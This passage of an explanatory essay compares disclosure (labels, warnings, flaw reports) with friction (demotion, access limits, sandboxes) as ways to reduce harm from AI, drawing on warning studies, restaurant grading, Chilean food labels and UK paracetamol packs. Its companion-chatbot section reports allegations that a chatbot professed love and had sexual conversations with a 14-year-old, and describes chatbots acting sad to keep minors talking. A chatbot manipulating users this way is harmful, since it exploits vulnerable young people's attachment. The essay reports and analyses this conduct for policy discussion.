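# Friction and disclosure as strategies for reducing harm from AI

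## What disclosure and friction are, and how their effects are measured

Disclosure and friction are two kinds of measures for reducing the harm that people do with artificial intelligence and the harm that AI systems do when they act on their own. Disclosure gives people information and lets them decide what to do with it. Examples include a label on an AI-made video and a notice to a software company about a security hole in its product. Friction changes the system so that a harmful action becomes slower, more expensive, less visible or impossible. For example, a social media feed can rank a false post lower, or an AI developer can limit a model's most dangerous functions to customers whose identity it has checked.

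Disclosure and friction are both older than today's AI. Facebook put warnings on disputed stories as early as December 2016, and web browsers were interrupting people on their way to malicious sites well before that. Lawmakers now use both, sometimes for the same problem. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), more than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign media that either require a disclaimer or ban its distribution. These two approaches fail for different reasons.

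### What has to happen for each to work

A disclosure prevents harm only if the person who receives it sees it, understands it and then acts differently. Researchers who study safety warnings break this process into stages. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) summarises a model in which a message goes from delivery through attention, comprehension, belief and motivation to behaviour, and the process can stop at any stage.

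A warning can lose much of its effect early, when people fail to notice or understand it. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) asked students to look up facts on Google and attached a warning to one of two suggested sources. Twenty students got a passive warning, a red icon and a line of bold text next to the search result, which did not stop them from doing anything. Four never noticed it, and nine noticed the icon but not the text. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 20 did not know they had encountered a disinformation warning, and all 13 had clicked through both times. The group clicked past the warning in 33 of 40 encounters. That number is probably a bit high, since the researchers had told everyone to start with the site that carried the warning, but that instruction does not easily explain why so many students failed to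 recognize the warning.

Friction can work without users noticing it. A demoted post reaches fewer people whether or not anyone learns of the demotion, and *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) rates demotion as hard for users to perceive and warnings as easy. But friction works only if it affects the harmful action and the actor doesn't switch to another app, account or model. Even a low barrier can be enough. *Levels of Friction*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that people often do vastly less of something when there is an obstacle, even one they could easily get over. This may apply less to a criminal who expects to be paid than to someone idly forwarding a rumour. People can also find ways around obstacles. *Fact and Friction* examined the restrictions built into the messaging service WhatsApp and found many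 ways to get round them.

Writers disagree about what counts as friction. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) defines it as design that makes sharing content more cumbersome. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) also includes notices that come with a nudge to stop and deliberate. It cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who reserves the word for barriers to conduct that people would otherwise carry out. Calo's usage is more useful for comparing friction with disclosure, because counting notices as friction leaves little to compare. Under his definition, a notice is disclosure unless it also obstructs, and friction ranges from a delay of a few seconds to a refusal of access.

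The same division appears in three settings where AI does harm: misinformation, cyber misuse (people using AI to break into computer systems) and AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as running code or using websites).

| Setting | Example of disclosure | Who receives the information | Example of friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | An AI label on a fabricated video of a candidate | The viewer | The platform ranks the video lower in its feed |
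| Cyber misuse | A private report of a flaw that an AI model has found, then an alert to firms that run the software | The software's maintainer, then the potential victims | The developer lets only users with a verified identity ask for attack code |
| AI agents | A running log of what the agent does | The operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the agent | A sandbox: a closed computing environment with no route to the open internet |

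The third column matters because one recipient may be able to do far more than another with equally good information. A viewer who heeds a label protects one person, or a few more if she decides not to share the video. A maintainer who acts on a report can remove the flaw for everybody who installs the update. In the cyber case, attackers can read a public alert too, which is a good reason to tell the maintainer first.

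### Measures that do both

Many real measures both inform people and put an obstacle in their way. One way to sort them is to consider whether each would still reduce harm with the obstacle but no words, and then with the words but no obstacle.

In the laboratory study, another 20 students met a full red warning page between the search result and the site, which they had to click through to continue. All of them noticed it, and they clicked past it in only 18 of 40 encounters. But seven of the 20 thought it was about a virus or some other security threat and backed out without reading it. The warning kept these seven off the site without informing them of anything true.

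Kaiser and colleagues then tried to find out why the warnings worked. They built a simulated search engine, recruited 238 online workers and tested eight full-page warnings. Some explained at length what disinformation is. The starkest showed a skull and crossbones and said only that the website was dangerous. In rounds with a warning, 86% of participants visited another source before answering, compared with 19% in rounds without one. The researchers also scored how well people understood each warning, on a scale from −2 to 2. Among liberal participants, the skull page scored −1.94 and the clearest explanation scored 1.41, but similar shares went to another source after seeing them (85% and 87%). The researchers detected no difference among conservatives either.

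The researchers suspect that the obstacle caused most or all of the effect, but they did not test this, and they concede that a page which explains nothing may work by frightening people instead. Some of the comparison groups were also small (39 people saw the clearest design), so the study could have missed a modest benefit from better wording. Turning back was also easy for these participants, because other results with the same answer were one click away. It would be harder for someone who badly wants to see one particular video.

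Karami calls a fact-check that also lowers a post's reach a composite intervention. During the 2020 US election, Twitter put warning labels on certain tweets and also disabled likes and plain retweets for them. Reddit's "quarantine" puts a community behind a click-through warning and also removes it from search results and recommendations. In both cases, the restrictions would still have an effect without the warning text. If sharing falls after a platform introduces a label and restrictions together, researchers can't tell how much the label contributed without an experiment that varies the two separately.

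An approval prompt, which makes an AI agent wait for a person to confirm an action, is mostly a form of disclosure rather than friction. It halts the agent only until the operator clicks, so an operator who approves without reading delays a harmful action by a couple of seconds. Its protective value depends on the operator reading the request, understanding it and sometimes refusing, which are the same conditions that disclosure needs to work.

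### Four outcomes that get confused

Whether a measure is judged to work depends a good deal on what researchers count, and they count at least four things. Exposure is how many people encounter a harmful item, or how many systems an attack reaches. Belief is what people think is true afterwards. Behaviour is what they do, such as sharing the post, installing the update or refusing the agent's request. Harm is the damage itself, such as stolen money, a vote cast because of a lie, or a hospital network that stops working.

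Research on warnings mostly measures belief and stated behaviour. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) reviews how such studies define success. The most common measure was perceived accuracy, usually a rating of how true a headline seems. The second was the intention to share, which some researchers measure by asking participants whether they would post an item, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the options. Both are easy to collect in a survey, but neither records how people normally behave on a real platform.

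One of the four outcomes can also change without the others. Zubairu and colleagues point out that people may change their minds about a claim and share it anyway. Conversely, the skull-and-crossbones page produced a large change in behaviour that was based on almost no understanding. Kaiser and colleagues leave open whether the people who went to a second source ended up with more accurate beliefs.

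Whether friction reduces exposure to bad posts can depend on whether exposure is measured as the number of bad posts people see or as the fraction of their feed that is bad. Jahn and colleagues built a computer simulation of a social network in which simulated users sometimes hit an obstacle when they tried to re-share a post. The obstacle alone reduced the number of posts, including bad ones, but left their average quality unchanged, so the bad fraction of the feed stayed the same. The unchanged quality is close to true by construction, since the obstacle in the model affects good and bad posts alike.

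How well changes in behaviour indicate changes in harm depends on the setting. Kaiser and colleagues cite a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, which kept users away from malware and phishing sites roughly 75–90% of the time. For malware, this behaviour is a decent proxy for harm, because most of the danger comes from visiting the site. The same researchers note that the harm from disinformation is more collective and diffuse. A reader skipping an article is therefore weak evidence that a warning improved an election. Similarly, in cyber misuse, the number of requests a developer blocks doesn't measure how many break-ins were prevented.

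### Two formulas

It helps to write down what each family has to get right. Take the harm that would occur with no measure at all as 100%. Then:

*Harm averted by disclosure = coverage × share who notice × effect on those who notice, less any harm from wrongly trusting unlabelled items*

*Harm averted by friction = coverage × effect × (1 − displacement)*

Coverage is the share of harmful items or actions that the measure reaches. Displacement is the share of blocked harm that returns by another route. Effect is the reduction in harm, so a drop in perceived accuracy can't be used as the effect without an estimate of how much it changes harm. In the disclosure formula, effect combines the later stages of the warning model (comprehension, belief, motivation, action) into one number.

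Now some invented figures, which describe no real platform. False AI-made videos spread before an election. Labels reach half of them, 60% of viewers notice the labels, and among those viewers the harm falls by a quarter:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5%

Suppose the platform demotes the videos instead. Demotion also reaches half of them and halves the harm they do, but 40% of the blocked harm comes back through other apps:

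0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, or 15%

With these numbers, friction averts twice as much harm as disclosure. If displacement rises from 0.4 to 0.8, friction averts 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% of the harm, less than disclosure does. The two measures avert equal harm when displacement is 0.7.

The deduction in the disclosure formula can matter as much. When a platform marks only some false stories, readers may assume the unmarked ones are true, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Suppose, to take another invented figure, that the unlabelled half of the videos does 5% more harm than it would have without the labels. The deduction is then 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points, which lowers the labels' net reduction in harm from 7.5% to 5%.

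This multiplication relies on two assumptions. Covering half the videos covers half the harm only if those videos are as harmful as the rest. A detector that catches clumsy fakes but misses skilful ones covers less of the harm than a count of videos suggests. Using 0.6 also assumes that the people who notice labels account for 60% of the harm. If they are mostly people who would have doubted the video anyway, the true figure is smaller.

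Displacement is the hardest term to estimate, and the best-developed evidence on it comes from crime prevention. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, tabulates the results. Across 572 checks, some displacement appeared in 26%, and the opposite, a spillover of benefit to places or targets outside the project, appeared in 27%. When benefits spill over, displacement is in effect negative, and friction prevents more harm than it blocks directly. These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved, so they can't be used as values in the formula. A subset of 13 studies is more relevant because it compares amounts, and it found that, on average,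 less crime moved to nearby areas than was prevented.

How well this applies to AI depends on who is being blocked and what alternatives they have. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has tightened security. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to look for another target, especially a familiar one nearby. Online, alternatives may be very easy to reach. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it beyond its developer's control, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established firms may shift activity to less scrupulous providers.

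Evaluators can also miss displacement when offenders move to places the evaluators have no data on. Platforms have this problem by default, since they mainly see their own logs. In the invented example, a platform that counted only harm on its own site would report that demotion had averted 25% of the harm, whether the true figure was 15% or 5%.

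## The case for informing users

A disclosure doesn't stop people from doing anything, so it gives them little reason to switch to another app or model. Supporters of disclosure also value this freedom for its own sake. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call regulatory mandates "blunt swords" that don't account for how much people differ. If a restaurant posts calorie counts, they argue, customers who want to lose weight can use them and others can ignore them. A limit on calories would bind both groups. All three describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, and Sunstein promoted it in government as head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

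The argument applies fairly directly to AI. A satirist, an advertiser and a fraudster may all use the same video generator, and a rule that slows or blocks the tool affects all three. Labelling the videos lets the satirist and the advertiser keep publishing theirs, while giving the fraudster's audience a reason to doubt what they see.

Labels can also inform users without requiring anyone to judge whether content misleads. A process label describes only how content was made ("made with AI"), whereas a harm label requires a judgment that the content is false or may mislead. In *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, Leibowicz (2024) thinks policymakers like AI labels because they don't give a few social media companies more power to judge content. She quotes the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, which argued that voters "deserve to know" whether the voices and images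 in political adverts are authentic.

Many lawmakers support informing users. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) cites the EU's AI Act and two bills that failed in the US Congress, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act. Meta announced a "Made with AI" label in 2024, and LinkedIn, Adobe and the BBC have adopted Content Credentials, which describe how a piece of media was made or edited.

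Another argument for disclosure is economic. Sellers advertise their products' strengths and keep quiet about the flaws. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the market may not correct this, because when one buyer pays for the information, others can learn it for free by watching what she avoids. Someone who posts a fake video is in the seller's position, because he knows that it is fake and won't volunteer the fact. Requiring him to say so looks cheaper than checking every video for truth. Weil, Graham and Fung, in *Targeting Transparency*, observe that governments increasingly turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

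These advantages are a bit smaller than they look. Meta also applied its label to photos with minor AI edits, such as an extended background. The photos' owners complained that the label felt like a punishment, and Meta reworded it to "AI Info". Leibowicz also notes that people often judge a label by who applied it, so a platform the public distrusts may not gain much by sticking to technical facts.

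### Targeted transparency

The best-known theory of when disclosure works comes from Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007). They study laws that make organisations publish comparable facts about their products or practices to achieve a particular public goal, which they call targeted transparency. By their count, reported in The American Prospect, the US federal government alone adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005.

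Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *From Food to Finance*, describe disclosure as a cycle. Users learn a new fact and change what they buy, whom they vote for or where they work. The firms or candidates that had to publish the fact notice the change and improve their product or conduct to win people back. The cycle starts only if the fact enters a decision that people already make, when and where they make it. It can also go wrong if users have different goals from the lawmakers. US nutrition labels aimed to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and often missed the saturated fat. Of the 15 US disclosure systems that Fung and colleagues analysed, some were highly effective, some moderately effective and others ineffective.

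*Transparency Policies*, a later brief by Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), lists six conditions under which disclosure works best. The right-hand column below applies them to an AI label on a fabricated campaign video.

| Condition | Example from Fung and colleagues | AI label on a fabricated campaign video |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information contributes to the harm, and disclosure can supply it | Shoppers can't tell which muffins contain trans fats | Holds for viewers who take the video for real |
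| People agree on how to measure the problem | Parents and officials dispute how to measure a school's performance | Holds for "made with AI", much less for "misleading" |
| The message is simple enough to communicate | Stars for a car's rollover risk work; toxic pollution has no simple measure | Holds: a few words are enough |
| Users are willing and able to act on it | Lifelong jaywalkers would ignore data on injuries | Doubtful for viewers who like what the video says |
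| Disclosers can improve | Small firms may lack the money to cut pollution | Fails for anyone who set out to deceive |
| Uneven results are acceptable | Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it, because lead harms children | Doubtful: voters who heed the label still live with the election result |

AI labels are weakest at the step where the discloser responds to users' choices. A restaurant with a bad grade has customers to win back, but the anonymous maker of a fake has none, and he gains by hiding what a disclosure law would require him to reveal. Fung and colleagues consider enforced fines for false reporting essential even for ordinary companies. A private report of a security flaw fits the theory much better, because the software's maintainer usually wants to know about the flaw and can fix it.

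### Restaurant grades and food labels

For about fifteen years, the standard proof that disclosure works was a card in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards, which took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now most restaurants had to show customers the result as an A, B or C. (Some cities within the county adopted the requirement later.)

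Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the sudden change as a natural experiment. They combined inspection scores for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 with the restaurants' revenue in tax records and hospital admissions across California. They found that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

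Jin and Leslie needed the hospital figure because inspectors might have started marking more generously once a low grade could cost a restaurant money, which would raise scores even if kitchens were no cleaner. They took the fall in illness as evidence that kitchens had become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the figure in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they had found that hospital admissions fluctuate so much that the trial would struggle to detect even the 20% effect they had assumed. They therefore analysed Los Angeles again, using hospital data for 1983–2009 and several decades of reported illnesses. A major salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mostly by a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced grade cards,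 and cases were already falling when it did. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants at all. When the researchers applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to central and northern California but find it insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The original claim would therefore hold only if the Los Angeles cards also made people healthier in the surrounding counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) raise roughly this question in the title of their rejoinder. The outbreak is a much simpler explanation because it accounts for both the timing and the geography.

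Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so those findings stand. But it is again possible that inspectors marked generously. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, an increase that either cleaner kitchens or lenient inspectors would produce.

Other evidence on hygiene grades is encouraging but not decisive. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports on a study in which the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. The study again compares one city with the rest of its state, so a regional outbreak could distort the result in the same way. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018), a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that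 posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others, and that a prominent alert cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to earn a second one, which is some sign that restaurants respond to disclosure.

Chile's food labels are a better-measured success. Since 2016, packaged foods above set thresholds for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat have had to carry a warning on the front, such as "High in sugar". Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, followed purchases at Walmart, which accounts for more than 40% of Chile's supermarket sales, from May 2015 to March 2018. Sugar fell from 27.3 to 24.9 grams per dollar spent, or 9%, and calories fell by 6%. When the researchers recalculated the figures as if every product had kept its 2016 recipe, sugar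 and calories still fell, but by less, which means that shoppers had changed what they bought and manufacturers had changed their recipes.

The differences between foods fit the theory of targeted transparency well. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, compared with only 10% for soft drinks. In a survey in Argentina, people already had accurate beliefs about soft drinks but not about cereal, so they had more to learn from labels on cereal. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023), an earlier paper on the cereal market, also attributed most of the switching to products that shoppers had wrongly believed to be healthy. Manufacturers' responses depended on cost. They reformulated nearly all the yogurts over the threshold, because other sweeteners can cheaply replace the sugar, but only 5% of the cookies, which may crumble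 without it.

These numbers do not isolate the effect of the labels, because they compare Chile before and after a law that also banned the sale of labelled products in schools and advertising of them to children under 14. They also measure purchases, not health. In categories that made up 59% of spending, either virtually all products were labelled or none were, so the labels did not help shoppers choose within those categories. If most online content ends up carrying an AI label, viewers will have the same problem.

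### Why mandated disclosure often fails

The most sweeping critics of disclosure are two law professors. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in three US states and surveyed the research on whether such rules work. They conclude that disclosure regularly fails to inform people or improve their decisions, and that failure is "inherent in the technique". In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

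Part of their argument is that many things have to go right for a disclosure to work. Before a reader reaches the stages of the warning model, lawmakers must pick the right facts and the discloser must present them honestly. If a disclosure had to get through six steps and each succeeded four times out of five (invented figures), it would work about a quarter of the time. Disclosures also compete with one another for attention. Bubb's *TMI?* highlights a passage in their later book about a man who tries to read every disclosure he meets in a day and has to pause the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial. Their most serious charge is that mandated disclosure drives out better regulation. Legislators who have passed a labelling law, for example, may feel that they have dealt with deepfakes.

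The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. That seems right. Their three main examples are loan terms, consent to medical treatment and contract boilerplate, where an inexperienced person has to absorb a lot of unfamiliar detail. A shopper can understand a "High in sugar" warning far more easily, and Chile's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure inherently fails. Still, the defenders had relied heavily on Los Angeles's restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues point out that Fung, Graham and Weil treated the grades as the archetype of good disclosure, and that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called them an "emblem of simplification".

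Another reply is that a disclosure can work even if hardly anyone reads it. Loewenstein and colleagues agree that limited attention and the habit of avoiding unwelcome facts can weaken or even reverse a disclosure's effect on readers. But they find that disclosers often change their behaviour more than readers do, which they call the telltale heart effect. For example, a US rule requiring information about hazardous chemicals at work appears to have influenced employers more than employees. Disclosure works this way only when the discloser cares about his reputation or his customers, which again excludes the anonymous maker of a fake.

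Disclosure can also make the people who disclose behave worse. An adviser who wants to be fair may feel less obliged to be after admitting a conflict of interest, because the client has been warned. Psychologists call this moral licensing. Similarly, a platform might label a harmful AI-generated fake video, consider its duty done and keep recommending it. People who receive a disclosure can also overreact. For example, a patient who learns of a doctor's financial interest might avoid the doctor altogether.

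Loewenstein and colleagues recommend that governments improve disclosure rather than give up on it. They suggest simpler, more standardised formats, and intermediaries such as unions that can interpret complicated information for the people it affects.

### Testing labels for comprehension

If labels fail because people overlook or misread them, one answer is to test them before relying on them, as regulators expect for drug and safety labels. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, proposes this for AI labels. He wants independent testers to publish three results:

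- the comprehension rate, or the share of users who can explain correctly what the label means;
- the false reassurance rate, which covers the implied truth effect and also how often people infer that labelled content must be harmless because somebody has disclosed it;
- accessibility, for example whether a screen reader can read the label aloud.

A label that people can't understand would not count as compliance, and platforms would have to repeat the tests whenever they redesigned their feeds. Irfan cites the cookie banner as a warning, because it was meant to offer a choice but taught many people to click "accept" without reading.

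Measuring false reassurance is the most valuable part of the proposal because it would quantify the deduction in the disclosure formula, which platforms could otherwise ignore. Publishing the results matters too, because companies rarely release detailed findings from their label tests. Leibowicz describes a March 2024 workshop at which some industry participants said that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good, partly by making people distrust accurate content. Regulators have used some ratings for years, yet Kim and Martin (2021) write in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that little is known about what consumers learn from them.

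However, passing a comprehension test would not show that a label reduces harm. Kaiser and colleagues' skull-and-crossbones page would have done badly on such a test, yet it changed people's behaviour. Conversely, in the experiment that Stanford HAI describes, a label changed people's beliefs about who had written a message but did not make the message significantly less persuasive.

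## The case for changing what the system allows

Even a label that everyone understands protects only those who act on it, and it does nothing to stop someone who means harm. The case for friction starts from these two weaknesses. Friction can protect people who never read a label, and it can also hinder criminals. A criminal who plans to break into a hospital's network already knows that the attack does damage, so a warning tells him nothing new, but he may need more time or money if an AI model won't write the attack code.

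### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has a standard version of this argument. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency CDC, ranks five ways to protect workers from most to least effective. The last column below adds a rough AI counterpart for each.

| Level | Workplace example | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Build the model without the dangerous ability |
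| Substitution | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Offer a chatbot that answers questions but doesn't act as a friend |
| Engineering controls | Barriers and ventilation | A sandbox around an AI agent |
| Administrative controls | Training and rest breaks | Usage rules, warnings and reminders |
| Personal protective equipment | Respirators and hard hats | A viewer's own habit of checking where a video came from |

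The order reflects how much effort each level requires from people. The top three levels reduce exposure "without significant human interaction". The bottom two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. A respirator, for example, helps only someone who wears it properly every time. A warning belongs near the bottom for the same reason. The CDC still recommends the lower levels while an employer is installing a higher-level control, or when the higher levels don't reduce the danger enough.

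The CDC also counts limits on access to dangerous areas as administrative controls. In a factory, such a limit depends on people obeying the sign on the door. Access limits are also a typical form of friction in AI, but there the software can enforce the limit itself, which makes it more like a barrier.

The hierarchy works less well against an adversary, who looks for ways around a control as a hazard like a toxic solvent does not. The CDC does say that a good engineering control should prevent users from interfering with it, but the typical case is a worker who removes a guard to save time. That worker has no reason to seek out the same hazard at another factory, whereas an attacker refused by one AI model will try another. Elimination has the same weakness, because removing an ability from one model doesn't remove it from others. Disclosure also isn't always near the bottom of the hierarchy,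 since a private report can get a software flaw fixed, which eliminates the hazard.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

One of the best-measured examples of friction comes from medicine. In September 1998 the UK limited packs of the common painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Interviews with hospital patients had shown that overdoses were often impulsive and that many people took whatever was already in the house. With smaller packs, people would have less paracetamol at home.

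In *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013) compared paracetamol deaths in England and Wales up to 2009 with the number expected from the trend before the law. They counted deaths that coroners had recorded as suicide or as of undetermined intent. There were 43% fewer deaths than expected, or 765 fewer over about 11 years. When they assumed, more conservatively, that deaths would not have kept rising without the law, the reduction was 36%.

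Hospital visits in Oxford for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses did not fall, averaging 567 a year before the law and 602 afterwards. This suggests that people took overdoses about as often but survived more of them. An earlier study by the same research group found that people took fewer tablets per overdose after the law, which fits this explanation.

Other researchers doubt that the law caused the fall in deaths. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that the death rate from paracetamol fell from 8.8 per million in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, but that deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell in a similar way. Fatal drug poisoning may have been declining regardless of the law.

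In *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) replied that both comparisons are misleading. The law had also limited packs of aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths could be evidence that the law worked. Doctors were also prescribing newer antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose. In the later, longer study, Gunnell and his co-authors adjusted for deaths from other drugs, and their estimate barely changed.

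The reply is persuasive on aspirin, but 765 may still be too high. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25% over the same period. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by that much without the law, the law reduced them by about 24% (0.57 ÷ 0.75 = 0.76). Moving the start date in the analysis to January 1998, when smaller packs began to appear, also removes the sudden drop in deaths, though the downward trend remains. Two studies in Scotland found no change. The law probably saved lives, but the number is uncertain.

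Gunnell and colleagues also could not measure how many people switched to another method. Total suicides fell over the period, though probably for other reasons as well. Buckley and Gunnell's example from Sri Lanka is more informative here because it covers suicides by all methods. The country's total suicide rate halved over ten years, coinciding with a ban on a few highly lethal pesticides.

### Friction that makes people pause

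Pack limits work even if nobody thinks about them, but Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, argues for friction because it helps people think. In an interview with the newsletter speculativefriction, *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, he says that online designers treat every delay as a drawback and have put speed and convenience ahead of reflection. A well-placed obstacle gives people time to consider the consequences of an action and notice alternatives.

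He compares this to traffic engineering. Towns put speed bumps on some residential streets, use other measures on highways, and never build a bump every five yards. Likewise, he doesn't want friction in every online interaction. He thinks the hard part is working out when to add it and in what form.

This kind of friction overlaps with disclosure. Michael Atleson, a former lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, makes this connection in speculativefriction's *Cautionary Tales and Compliance*. He says companies often have to add an obstacle, such as something the customer must read or click before buying, to make a disclosure in an advert clear enough. He also thinks a useful pause should involve more than ticking a box.

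A pause helps people who would choose differently if they thought about it, such as someone about to forward a rumour or send money to a caller using a cloned voice. It does little to stop a fraudster, whose choice is already deliberate. Frischmann's argument therefore supports friction for users much more than friction against attackers. Friction for users also depends partly on their attention, as disclosure does.

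### Companion chatbots and users who already know

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use as friends, romantic partners or confidants. They are a hard case for disclosure because a notice discloses that the companion is artificial, and most users already know that.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the site Character.AI. *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) notes that, according to a lawsuit by Setzer's mother, the site carried a notice in small text that read, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" The lawsuit also alleged that the chatbot, based on a Game of Thrones character, told him it loved him and had sexual conversations with him.

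His mother sued in October 2024. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused the death or whether a more prominent notice would have made a difference.

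Lawmakers first responded partly with more notices. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 state laws required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and required a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. California's 2025 law also requires periodic reminders to minors that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). From January 2027, Washington will require a reminder at least every three hours, and every hour for minors.

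Some laws also change the product. Washington's law bars chatbots from using certain techniques on minors, such as encouraging them to keep secrets from trusted adults. Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that in September 2026 California's governor signed limits on children's chatbot sessions. Unlike a reminder to take a break, a session limit does not leave the decision to stop to the child.

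New York went further in October 2026. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a law that restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child confided in an earlier conversation. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when a young user tries to leave, which keeps the user talking out of guilt, and a notice would not remove that pressure.

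#### Do reminders help?

The evidence on reminding people that a chatbot is not human is mostly indirect, and much of it is discouraging. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may do nothing or even do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to several studies in which people knew that their companion was not human and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and therefore won't judge or tease them. A reminder could encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment. It could also make an isolated person feel lonelier or, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper, not an experimental study, and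 they call for more research into how and when to remind people.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found a similar pattern in 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that appeared to come from teenagers. Some posters knew the companion was artificial but still became attached to it and felt guilt, grief or distress. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so we can't use their results to estimate how common such feelings are.

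In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who rated chatbot responses liked a chatbot less and trusted its competence less when it said it was an AI, but their emotional trust in it did not fall. If this holds outside the experiment, reminders that a companion is an AI may make it less appealing without weakening the bond that worries lawmakers.

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study by more hopeful researchers, who think that reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users don't know that the chatbots aren't real. A reminder gives those users a fact they lack, as disclosure should. But an hourly schedule is a crude way to reach them, because it treats them the same as everybody else.

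The main disagreement is about when to show reminders. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in those conversations. An experiment could settle this by randomly varying when users see reminders and then following the users for several months.

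#### Does changing the product help?

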